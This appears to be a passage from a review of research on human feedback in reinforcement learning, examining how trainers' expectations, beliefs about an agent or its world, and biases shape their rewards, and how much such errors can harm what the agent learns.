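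*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports on 18 people who trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stood in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. She had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen could be in about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

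Like the cleaning robot, Sophie learned by Q-learning. Trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 whenever they liked. The instructions said they could also click on an object first to make the reward about that object. The program ignored the choice of object, and the researchers had included the option only to find out what people were trying to say. All but one of the trainers taught the task successfully.

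Most trainers used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described rewards as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie couldn't have done anything useful with it yet, so the researchers took these rewards to mean "use this one". In interviews, many trainers said they had meant to point out the next object.

Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken. If Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl to mean "now take this", the program raises the value it assigns to putting the eggs back. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) describes a way around this problem for the robot Nexi. Nexi announced its next action aloud while carrying out the current one, and the trainer had two extra buttons for approving or disapproving of the announced action.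 The system was a prototype, and the paper doesn't compare it with ordinary training.

Trainers also favoured praise, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of their rewards on average. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging Sophie, or may have given up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) found that people training a program to play Tetris also gave more praise than punishment.

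The third finding was that trainers changed their behaviour as they got to know the robot. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. Participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond immediately. Many described Sophie as learning in stages. Q-learning looks like this from outside because its progress often shows only when the robot starts again after a failure. People also used object rewards less as the session continued, and many said, correctly, that these "did not seem to be working".

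Thomaz and colleagues conclude that trainers adjust their feedback to their mental model of the learner. The evidence for these mental models comes from interviews after the game, so it can't establish that trainers' beliefs changed before their feedback did. Trainers may also have sent more rewards because they had become quicker with the mouse.

### Changing the robot to suit its trainers

Thomaz and Breazeal then altered Sophie to make better use of what people were trying to communicate. They first gave trainers a separate way to direct its attention: right-clicking on an object made the program try to choose an action involving that object. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, report that this significantly improved several measures of learning. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the whole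 series, adds that ordinary players' robots needed fewer actions and failed less often. In a summary of the pair's 2008 article on the experiments, MacQuarrie (2012) reports a 39% reduction in actions, but that figure comes from an expert who followed a strict training routine, not from ordinary players.

Another version of Sophie looked for a second at the object involved in each action it was considering. Players with this version timed their guidance better. The share of guidance that arrived when Sophie had three or more equally good options rose from 36% to 48%. But Sophie also paused for longer when it had more options, which gave players more time to step in, so their understanding of the robot may not have improved at all. Li and colleagues note that the gaze made guidance less redundant but didn't improve learning any further.

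The series also tested both explanations for the lean towards praise. MacQuarrie reports that players' positive and negative rewards became more balanced when they could address a reward to Sophie itself, separately from the situation in the kitchen. This suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. Thomaz also made Sophie react visibly to criticism by having it undo its last action, where possible, after a clearly negative reward. For example, it would put down eggs it had just picked up.

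In a comparison with 97 players, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4 with the undo response. Sophie also needed 21% fewer actions to bake its first cake. The total number of actions in training fell by 12%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Going back after a mistake may help Sophie explore this kitchen whatever the trainer believes, so these gains don't show that people's original feedback was based on a mistaken view of Sophie.

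### The same step from a good dog and a bad dog

A drop in praise during training could mean that trainers expect more as the learner improves, or that they are tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations by having people judge dogs that had different histories but took the same step at the same point in training.

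Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them what each label meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved according to its label for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so its first step was identical for everyone. Participants rated that first step on the same kind of slider as in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, scored from −50 to 50.

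| What the dog had done in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took a longer permitted route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of bad dogs tended to praise the step, while the other trainers tended to punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, because it depends on the learner's current policy. Tiredness can't explain the difference, since all the trainers had given feedback for the same number of rounds. The difference between the alright and good groups could be chance, but both differed clearly from the bad group. Feedback still varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of over 20 points.

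The researchers changed both what people were told about the dog and what they saw it do, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. It would be interesting to know how people would respond to a dog that has a bad reputation but behaves well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback can be good teaching. A trainer can reward a clumsy action because it improves on what the learner was doing, then punish it once the learner can do better, so the learner always has a way to improve. The trainer can also give larger rewards for larger improvements, and less feedback as the learner masters the task. Feedback has all these properties if it measures an action's advantage over the learner's current policy. The team based the learning algorithm COACH on this idea.

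Advantage doesn't explain the alright group's feedback, however. A dog that takes its usual route does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet this group gave the harshest punishments. These trainers may have compared the dog's route with the ideal one as well as with its past routes, or they may have lost patience after two rounds without improvement.

### What a fixed-reward learner makes of this

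We can use the four squares with the dirt and the vase to work out how changing feedback affects a program that expects the same action always to earn the same feedback. Suppose the trainer's feedback equals the advantage of the robot's first move. At first the robot habitually drives into the vase, then it learns to go straight to the exit, and finally it learns to clean the dirt before leaving. At each stage it tries "right" and "left" once each.

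| The robot's usual first move | Value of its usual run | Feedback for right (exit) | Feedback for left (dirt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, onto the vase | −1 | +1.95 | +0.60 |
| Right, towards the exit | 0.95 | 0 | +0.41 |
| Left, onto the dirt | 1.36 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Average over the three stages | | +0.51 | +0.34 |

Going straight to the exit is worth 0.95 at every stage, but the feedback for it falls from +1.95 to −0.41 as the trainer's expectations rise. The feedback for "left" starts low because a robot that always drives into the vase would hit it on the way back from the dirt.

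A program that averages all the feedback for each move rates "right" above "left", so it stops cleaning the dirt. It still gives full weight to the praise for "right", even though that praise only meant that leaving was better than breaking the vase. If it used only the feedback from the last stage, it would correctly choose "left".

The numbers in this example are for a trainer who judges advantages perfectly and equal practice at every stage. With real people the errors would vary, but the problem also occurs in practice. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a physical robot that could unlearn a behaviour as its trainer's praise tapered off. The robot used TAMER, the method behind Nexi's program. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed reward.

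### Ratings after a better player

A trainer's expectations can also come from watching a different performance. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 900 people on contrast effects, in which a judgement shifts away from whatever the person judged just before. Researchers had already found such effects in sports judging and speed dating.

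Participants watched videos of programs playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout, and rated each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The researchers compared ratings of a moderately good player. Some people rated it first, while others had just watched a beginner or an expert. Each group had about 30 to 40 people after the researchers dropped those who failed a comprehension check.

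In all three games, people rated the moderate player higher after rating a beginner, and lower after rating an expert, than people who rated it first. The comparison is imperfect because the groups rated the moderate player at different points in the order, but order alone would not raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other. When the researchers displayed the score in Pong, ratings still rose after a beginner, but the drop after an expert was no longer clear (p = 0.07). The effect was also uncertain in Pong when the moderate player had completed 80% of its training, perhaps because it already looked much like the expert.

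These raters weren't teaching anyone, so they had no reason to mark a player down to push it to improve. That makes their ratings better evidence of a bias in judgement than the feedback to the dogs, which may mix bias with deliberate teaching. The dog trainers had also just watched two rounds of good or bad behaviour, so a contrast effect could explain part of what MacGlashan and colleagues found. But rating a whole game is quite different from responding to single actions, and the Atari experiments don't measure how much the bias affects feedback during training.

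Ramesh and colleagues used simulated trainers to explore how it might affect learning. These trainers started with the game's own rewards and scaled them down as the program's best score rose. In Pong, which also has penalties, they penalized mistakes lightly at first and more heavily later. The researchers varied how steeply the scaling changed, and whether it changed at every new record, every two million steps or only once, halfway through. The table gives average scores at the end of training for some of the conditions.

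| Game | Undistorted rewards | Linear change, once | Linear change, every record | Exponential change, every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The paper emphasizes a loss of up to 98%, which matches the Breakout result. But a single linear change improved the program's performance in all four games, and Beam Rider scores were slightly higher even when the linear scaling changed at every record. This may be because smaller rewards lead to smaller updates, which can steady a program late in training.

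The researchers didn't fit the scaling to the ratings from their experiments, so the 98% isn't an estimate of the damage human trainers do. The simulations suggest that frequent or steep changes in a trainer's standards are more dangerous than occasional, gradual ones.

### Showing the learner's uncertainty or its score

A designer might try to improve feedback by showing trainers more information about the learner. In the Tetris study by Li and colleagues, trainers who saw a graph of the program's uncertainty gave far more feedback, but their programs didn't play visibly better. Another group of 16 trainers saw a graph of how many lines the program had cleared in each game. They gave 1.7 times as much feedback as the control group and spent more than twice as long training. Their programs ended up clearing an average of 1,242 lines a game, compared with 927 in the control group.

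According to the paper's abstract, performance increased only when trainers saw the score. The averages are consistent with this, but neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.27 for the score graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), so the experiment doesn't show which display is better for learning.

The extra feedback may have helped so little because of how this program defined "uncertainty". The program compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which it had already received feedback, and the uncertainty bar was high if they were very different. Any feedback, right or wrong, would therefore lower the bar. A trainer who believed that a lower bar meant a better-informed player could have pressed buttons just to bring it down.

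To test this idea, Li and colleagues took the control group's feedback and added random praise or punishment to some of the moves that trainers had not commented on. When they did this 25% of the time, the resulting programs played about as badly as those from the uncertainty group. Careless button-pressing could therefore have produced the result, but the simulation isn't direct evidence that it did, because the team chose the 25% rate to match the uncertainty group's performance.

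Li and colleagues conclude that people work to improve whatever measure they see. The graph was accurate, but trainers could easily misinterpret the quantity it showed.

### Does seeing a mind make feedback worse?

These experiments don't establish that people give flawed feedback because they treat programs as minds. Thomaz and colleagues interpret the praise and guidance for Sophie as signs that people treated the robot socially and as an intentional agent, but the researchers didn't measure what mental states anyone ascribed to it. People can also adjust feedback to a learner's ability without ascribing mental states to it. An engineer who thinks of the virtual dog as a list of numbers can still be pleased when it improves after performing badly.

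Knox and colleagues instead changed what people believed about their own role. In their experiment, 57 students watched a program play Tetris and pressed keys to mark good and bad moves. The program learned from all of them, but only 27 knew they were teaching it. The other 30 thought they were critiquing a recording of a program that was learning.

Teachers and critics gave feedback about equally often, and their programs learned to play about equally well. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. Some of the researchers had expected teachers to stop giving feedback once the program played reasonably well, while others had expected them to pay closer attention than critics.

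This result doesn't fit well with the idea that feedback is mainly a message to the learner. People who thought the program was a recording had no learner to send a message to, yet their feedback taught just as well. They may have been judging each move. However, the instructions asked everyone to press a key for good and bad moves, and people responded so often that the groups could not have differed much in frequency. Both groups also believed they were watching a program that learned, so the experiment didn't test whether they saw a mind in it.

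In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues changed the program's behaviour instead. For 30 trainers, the program was designed to choose worse moves whenever they gave feedback less often. Another 30 saw the same pattern of bad moves, but unconnected to their own feedback. A further 19 trained a program that always chose the move it rated best.

Bad behaviour didn't significantly increase feedback overall. Among trainers whose programs had learned to play reasonably well, the attention-seeking version seemed to get more feedback, but that group had only 10 trainers and the difference was still uncertain. The well-behaved programs learned best. The researchers suggest that the bad moves gave the other programs less useful examples to learn from, or that frustration made their trainers' feedback worse.

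The closest evidence linking how trainers relate to a learner with how well it learns comes from a questionnaire in the study by Li and colleagues. Among trainers who saw the uncertainty graph, those who described themselves as more empathetic tended to end up with worse programs (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have been especially keen to relieve the program's apparent uncertainty. But only 38 people across the three groups filled in the questionnaire, and the other two groups showed no such correlation. The researchers also tested 24 correlations, and this one would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Besides, empathy is a trait of the trainer rather than a view of the learner, and an empathetic person may not think that a Tetris program has feelings.

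None of these studies measured both how much trainers saw the learner as having a mind and how well it learned from them. Hilpert and colleagues' observers never taught a robot, so their answers don't provide this evidence either. It is still unknown whether seeing a mind in the learner makes feedback worse, makes it better or has no effect.

Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same learning program and randomly varying how they describe it, for example as a student with goals or as a table of numbers that the feedback updates. Random assignment matters because people who readily see minds in machines may also differ in patience or experience with computers. Before training, participants would explain some of the learner's behaviour and predict its response to a few rewards. The researchers would then record the participants' feedback and test what the program had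 learned.

The predictions would help to show whether trainers who describe the learner in mental terms also expect it to understand a hint or remember a warning as a person would, which might make their feedback worse. They might instead use those terms but still predict the learner correctly and teach it well.

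## Do false beliefs about an agent or its world change the feedback people give?

Two experiments gave randomly assigned groups different information about an agent or its world, then examined their feedback. Dandekar and colleagues influenced how well people thought a car could drive. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) influenced how slippery people thought the ground was. Neither experiment dealt with whether the learner has a mind.

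### A car that drives well or badly

Dandekar and colleagues proposed a formula for preference labels that, unlike the usual one, includes the trainer's opinion of the learner. They ran an experiment to test whether that opinion affects people's choices.

Some participants watched a car drive well, some watched it drive badly, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, so nobody could choose just by spotting an offence. If people judged only the drives they were comparing, the three groups should have given similar answers.

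The groups' answers differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen good driving answered differently from those who had seen bad driving (p = 0.015). The difference between these two groups was moderate (Cliff's delta = 0.31), and their answers overlapped a lot. If there are no ties, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

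Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which saw no video. The experiment therefore can't show whether the good driving raised people's opinion of the car, the bad driving lowered it, or both. If the control group's true average lay halfway between the other two, an experiment with 46 people per group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference from either.

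How the team arrived at those 46 is a bigger concern. Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the filters for attention and confidence, and the analysis used only answers given with the highest confidence. But people reported their confidence after watching the video, so the video could have affected which answers were included. Suppose the bad driving made cautious people surer of their choices and bold people less sure of theirs. The analysis would then exclude more of the bold answers, and the group would look more cautious even if nobody had changed their mind.

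A video of bad driving may also remind people that driving is dangerous, which might make them prefer safer drives no matter which car they expected to do the driving. Showing another group the same bad driving by a different car would test this.

### Correcting a robot arm that usually fails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, varied the skill of a physical robot. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push it towards the right hole at any time. They thought that they would earn more if the robot succeeded and that it was learning from them, but it followed preset paths. It headed for the right hole in 75% of the 64 trials for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

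When the arm moved efficiently, or in a way designed to make its goal obvious, people corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. On average, the competent robot had 14% to 16% of its path left when corrected, compared with 4% to 5% for the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and wait longer. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people gave harsher feedback to dogs with a better record.

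The paper also reports that people missed more of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot (11.3%) than with the competent one (2.8%), but its own figures contradict this. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 trials. If people had missed 11.3% of those, they would have left alone about 5.4 failures and at most 16 successes, so failures would make up about a quarter of the trials they left alone. Averaging across people could lower that share, but not below about 8%, and the paper reports a share of 4.1%.

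The figures would fit if the paper had swapped the labels of these two measures. Missing 4.1% of 48 failures means missing about two, and two failures among 18 uncorrected trials is 11%. For the competent robot, the paper reports that 7.1% of uncorrected trials were failures. If 7.1% was really the share of failures people missed, they missed about one failure in 16, which would be roughly 2% of the trials they left alone. A swap would mean that people missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures than of the incompetent robot's, as the researchers originally predicted. The reported rates of unnecessary corrections (9.8% for the competent robot and 2.0% for the incompetent one) may have a similar problem.

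The timing result doesn't depend on those labels, but beliefs may not explain it. The incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, so its supervisors may have waited longer because they were tired of pushing it. The timing analysis also treats nearly 2,000 corrections from 60 people as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

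### Planning a walk along a cliff

Shaheen and colleagues changed people's beliefs without having them watch the learner. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wants a cookie on the other side of a grid with holes in it. The researchers told participants they would never see Elfie walk the route, because watching her slip or stay upright might have changed their minds about the ground.

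The researchers computed the best routes for two kinds of ground. On both, Elfie lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and gained 10 for the cookie. On stable ground, she always went where she meant to go. On slippery ground, she had a one in three chance of sliding towards the hole whenever she stepped on a tile next to one. Before discounting, each such step carries an expected loss of about 33 points. A planner who thinks the ground is slippery will therefore accept a long detour, while one who thinks it is stable has no reason to avoid those tiles.

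The researchers showed participants pictures of dry grass and ice, then randomly assigned each person to play on one of the two surfaces. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on one well away from them. They also drew some routes themselves, so the researchers had a record of each person's beliefs and habits before trying to change them.

Next came "more information", again at random. One text began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and explained that cliff edges were completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles sloping towards the cliffs. About half of the participants therefore received a text that contradicted their pictures. Everyone then rated the chance of slipping again and played three games, each with five maps:

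- In the comparison game, they chose between a route planned for stable ground and one planned for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they changed a planned route by dragging points on it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles in Elfie's way. Each obstacle kept her route up to that point and made her replan the rest.

The researchers scored all three games on the same scale:

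score = (d_stable + 125 − d_slippery) / 2

Here d_stable and d_slippery are the average distances between a participant's routes and the routes planned for stable and slippery ground. The number 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that hugs the edge of the map. A high score means the participant's feedback suited slippery ground.

### From the text to the feedback

The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether the texts changed people's feedback by changing their beliefs about the ground. This method splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here, the intermediate variable was the second rating of how likely Elfie was to slip beside the holes.

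The analysis estimates how much the text changed the rating, and how much feedback varied with the rating among people who had read the same text. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect. The direct effect is how much the text changed feedback among people with the same rating. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A negative effect means the safe text lowered the rating or made feedback less cautious.

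| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on the slip rating | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback for each step up in the rating | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| Indirect effect | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Direct effect | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Indirect and direct effects together | −1.07 | −0.99 |

Both intervals for the indirect effect exclude zero, so Shaheen and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the ground account for part of the text's effect. The indirect effect looks larger with the grass pictures, but the difference could be due to chance.

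The last row is the strongest evidence in the experiment. The text changed feedback by about one standard deviation with either set of pictures, and this result doesn't depend on the mediation analysis being right because the researchers assigned the texts at random. The effect also didn't differ detectably between the three games. It may still have been stronger in some games than in others, but the result gives no reason to think that switching from preference labels to corrections would solve the problem.

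### Why random assignment doesn't settle the middle step

Nobody randomly assigned the slip ratings. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why this matters with an example. Some students have weekly quizzes, which make them study more, and their grades go up. A researcher wants to know how much of the improvement came from the extra study. But students who love maths study more and also do other things that help their grades. If an extra hour of study really raises a grade by one percentage point, the analysis might estimate the effect at two points because it includes the effect of those other things. It would then overstate how much the quizzes helped by making students study.

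Elfie's planners could differ in a similar way. A generally anxious person may think slipping is likely and also prefer wide detours, even if the rating doesn't affect the route. Shaheen and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for the ratings and routes they collected before the text, which should remove much of the effect of lasting differences in caution.

It can't remove the influence of differences that the text creates. The words "BE CAREFUL!" may make some people nervous, and nervousness could affect the rating and the routes separately. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* makes the general point that randomly assigning a treatment doesn't ensure an accurate estimate of the link between the mediator and the outcome.

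People also gave the rating straight after reading a text that nearly gave them the answer. Someone who has just read that edges are completely safe will probably say that Elfie is unlikely to slip there, so the rating partly tests whether people had read the text. Psychologists call such a question a manipulation check. According to *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (2018), using one as the mediator gives only correlational evidence of the process, even in a randomised experiment. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, found in simulations that the estimates become unstable when the manipulation works well and the check measures it accurately, because the treatment and the check then contain nearly the same information and the analysis has trouble separating them.

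Errors in the rating could have the opposite effect and make beliefs look less important than they were. One answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what somebody thinks about a whole landscape. Two people who both chose 4 may have imagined quite different chances of slipping. If the text caused that difference, the analysis would count its influence as direct, even though it worked through their beliefs. So the direct effect doesn't show that people followed the text without believing it.

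The split between −0.59 and −0.48, or between −0.33 and −0.66, is therefore much less certain than the total. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends an approach based on experimental design, which Simonsohn summarises as using several manipulations that should change the mediator by different amounts. For Elfie, separate groups could read that the chance of slipping is 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 3. If feedback changed in step with the ratings across all the groups, beliefs would be a more convincing explanation.

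### Belief or playing along?

People might also have followed the text because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose. But the danger text said that Elfie could slip off a cliff if her plan took her past an edge, which is close to an instruction to avoid edges for anyone trying to keep her alive.

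Research on demand effects, in which participants try to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, is fairly reassuring. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *Demand effects in survey experiments* covers studies with over 12,000 participants and argues that several features of online survey experiments protect against them.

Another problem, which these papers don't address, is that Elfie's world is made up. When a game's designers say the ground is slippery, players have no reason to doubt them and nothing to check the claim against. Players can accept it as a rule of the game and plan sensibly without believing it the way a trainer believes a real floor is slippery. A trainer usually forms that belief from experience, might hold it only vaguely, and might keep it after seeing evidence against it.

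The experiment also had no actual terrain for participants to be wrong about, because Elfie never walked. Someone who read "Relax" on a picture of ice was no more mistaken than someone who read "BE CAREFUL!" on a picture of grass. The result shows that people with different information about the world give different feedback about the same routes. If the game is a fair model of real training, a trainer with false information would therefore give different feedback from one with true information.

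In real training, people could usually watch the learner act, which might correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this would always happen, because a trainer who fears the edge may never let the learner near it and so never see that it is safe.

### Skill and dynamics

The evidence is stronger for beliefs about the world than for beliefs about the learner's skill. The cliff experiment analysed 211 people, tested three kinds of feedback and found an effect of about one standard deviation. The driving experiment tested only one kind of feedback, comparisons, discarded many participants and found a smaller effect. Its Cliff's delta of 0.31 would correspond to a bit more than half a standard deviation if the scores were normally distributed. But a text stating that edges are deadly is a much more direct way to change beliefs than a video of bad driving, so the larger effect doesn't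 mean that beliefs about the world matter more to trainers.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), the paper by Reddy and others on poor demonstrations, had already given some indirect evidence about dynamics. Its algorithm observed people playing a game badly and found a version of the game's physics in which their moves would have been closer to the best ones. The researchers then used that version to translate people's moves for the real game, and the players succeeded more often and crashed less. This suggests that the players had been acting on a mistaken idea of the physics, but the study inferred that idea from their play and didn't change it to see what would happen. Shaheen and colleagues did try to change what people believed.

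Each experiment may have changed more than the belief it was meant to change. The danger text attributed the danger to the ground, but participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, and someone could give a high rating because they pictured her as clumsy. Similarly, people who watch a car drive badly may conclude that it handles poorly or that the road is bad. The difference matters because a better driver would solve only one of these problems. An experiment could separate beliefs about Elfie from beliefs about the ground by showing people the same slip and telling some that Elfie had walked there many times without falling, and others that everyone falls there.

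Neither team trained an agent on people's answers, and Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge the lack of such an end-to-end test. Shaheen and colleagues describe the harm they would expect when a trainer thinks a safe shortcut is dangerous and steers the learner around it. Because the learner assumes that she knows the terrain as well as it does, it concludes that she prefers longer routes.

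## How much worse does the agent learn?

Most estimates of how much a trainer's false beliefs harm learning come from mathematics and simulated trainers. Both require a formula for how a trainer chooses a label.

### Three formulas for the same label

The usual formula assumes that trainers compare the rewards collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that trainers compare the quality of the decisions instead. Their formula scores each action by its advantage under the best possible policy. This advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and they call the shortfall regret.

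Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the one the trainer expects the agent to follow after training. A clip's score is then

B = A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …

where A is the advantage under the expected policy. These scores take the place of the sums of rewards in the usual formula for the chance of a label.

A trainer who expects a faultless agent gives the same labels under this formula as under the regret formula.

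The formulas can give conflicting results for the cleaning robot's two clips. In clip 1, the robot goes straight to the exit, and in clip 2, it cleans the dirt and returns to the starting square. The table uses α = 1 and γ = 0.95. In the last row, the trainer expects the robot to clean the dirt and then drive into the vase.

| What the trainer compares | Score of clip 1 | Score of clip 2 | Chance that clip 1 gets the label |
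|---|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip | 0.95 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Advantage under the best possible policy | −0.41 | 0 | 40% |
| Advantage under the expected policy | 1.35 | 0 | 79% |

Under the third formula, the trainer favours clip 1, where the robot goes straight to the exit, if she thinks it has more than about a 23% chance of hitting the vase on its way back.

Knox and colleagues tested the first two formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a map. The regret formula predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the reward formula (lower is better, and guessing would score 0.69). The regret formula typically gave people's answers a probability of about 57%, and the reward formula about 54%, so neither predicts individual answers well. The third formula has had no such test. The driving-video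 experiment showed that expectations affect labels, but it didn't compare how well the formulas predict them.

The van study also measured how much a wrong formula can hurt learning when the labels come from real people. Knox and colleagues used each formula to infer a reward from the labels, then computed the best policy for that reward. With the first batch of labels, the policy from the reward formula did worse than driving at random, so they collected a second batch, chosen to help that formula, to make the comparison fairer.

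The reward formula can't be used to detect a constant added to every step's reward if both clips have the same number of steps and there is no discounting, because the constant cancels out. The labels therefore can't show whether the van should lose or gain a point at each step. If the algorithm assigns a gain, the van will avoid its destination to keep driving.

### When a risky action is worth taking

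Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the effect of a trainer's expectations with a task of two choices. The agent can take a safe action, which ends the task with nothing, or a risky one, which leads to a second choice between a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1. The trainer labels only the first choice. If the agent will later pick the win with probability p, the risky action is worth

γ[p − (1 − p)] = γ(2p − 1)

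This is positive only if p is above one half. The reward formula rates the two actions equally because neither earns anything on the first step. The regret formula always favours the risky action.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent will pick the win 40% of the time, so the risky action is worth −0.19. A trainer who expects 60% thinks it is worth +0.19 and labels it as better, which lowers the agent's expected return by 0.19. A trainer who expects 40% when the actual rate is 60% lowers it by the same amount, because she steers the agent away from the risky action. But a trainer who expects 95% when the actual rate is 55% does no harm, even though her estimate is further off, because the risky action is the right choice at either rate.

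The trainer could also label the agent's bad second choice and teach the agent to win, so that she wouldn't need to plan around that choice. Dandekar and colleagues agree that she should assume faultless behaviour if she has unlimited, error-free labels and the agent can carry out any policy. Her expectations of how the agent will behave matter when the labels run out before it has learned to win, or when it can't act perfectly however well she teaches it.

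### What one wrong value can cost

Dandekar and colleagues compare the trainer's belief with an ideal one. A belief is ideal if the labels it produces for a fixed set of clips lead the agent to the best policy it can learn from those clips. The researchers use this ideal as a reference point and don't expect anyone to calculate it.

Their theorem concerns a trainer whose belief differs from the ideal by δ in the value of one action. If J is the discounted total reward the agent can expect, then

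J(trained agent) ≥ J(ideally trained agent) − δ/(1 − γ)

The proof assumes that each clip is a single step and that the trainer always prefers the action she values more. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation and follows all the labels. The agent therefore picks whichever action the trainer values most. One wrong action value can change the agent's choice in only one situation, s′, and only if the error is bigger than the gap in value between that action and the best one.

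The proof then uses a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma. For two policies that differ only in s′, it gives

J(trained agent) − J(ideally trained agent) = d(s′)/(1 − γ) × [Q(s′, wrong action) − Q(s′, right action)]

Here d(s′) is the share of the trained agent's discounted time spent in s′, and the Q values are those of the ideally trained agent. The wrong action can be worse than the right one by at most δ, because the error could not have hidden a larger difference. Since d(s′) is at most 1, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ).

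With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 could lose the agent up to 2 points. On the four squares, the best run scores 1.36 and the worst −1, so this limit rules out very little. Yet an error of 0.1 wouldn't change the robot's first move, because the best two moves differ by more than that. The limit is loose because it allows for an agent that spends all its time in the one situation the trainer misjudged. In the task with the safe and risky actions, the first choice comes up only once, so d(s′) is 0.05 and the agent can lose at most δ.

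If the trainer is inconsistent, even small errors have some effect. In the version of the theorem for noisy labels, the agent also chooses at random, favouring actions the trainer values more. Suppose an ideally trained agent would pick a bad action 10% of the time. If α is 10 and the trainer overvalues that action by 0.1, the agent will pick it 23% of the time.

Neither version covers neural networks, which Dandekar and colleagues leave to future work. A network doesn't store each situation separately, so a wrong label for one situation can change its behaviour in others.

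The proof also assumes that the values in the ideal belief are what the trained agent would really earn. The definition of an ideal belief doesn't guarantee this, because a belief can lead to the right labels with the wrong values. Suppose nobody labels the second choice and the agent always picks the loss. A trainer who gives the agent a 49% chance of winning correctly prefers the safe action, so her belief counts as ideal. Another trainer, who gives it a 51% chance, prefers the risky action. Their values for the risky action differ by only 0.038, so the theorem would limit the damage to 0.76, but the agent loses 0.95. The theorem holds if δ measures how far the trainer's values are from what the agent would really earn, which is how Dandekar and colleagues describe accurate beliefs elsewhere in the paper.

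### Several errors at once

When a trainer has several values wrong, the paper uses the same limit but replaces δ with the largest error. This limit fails if she overvalues one action and undervalues another in the same situation.

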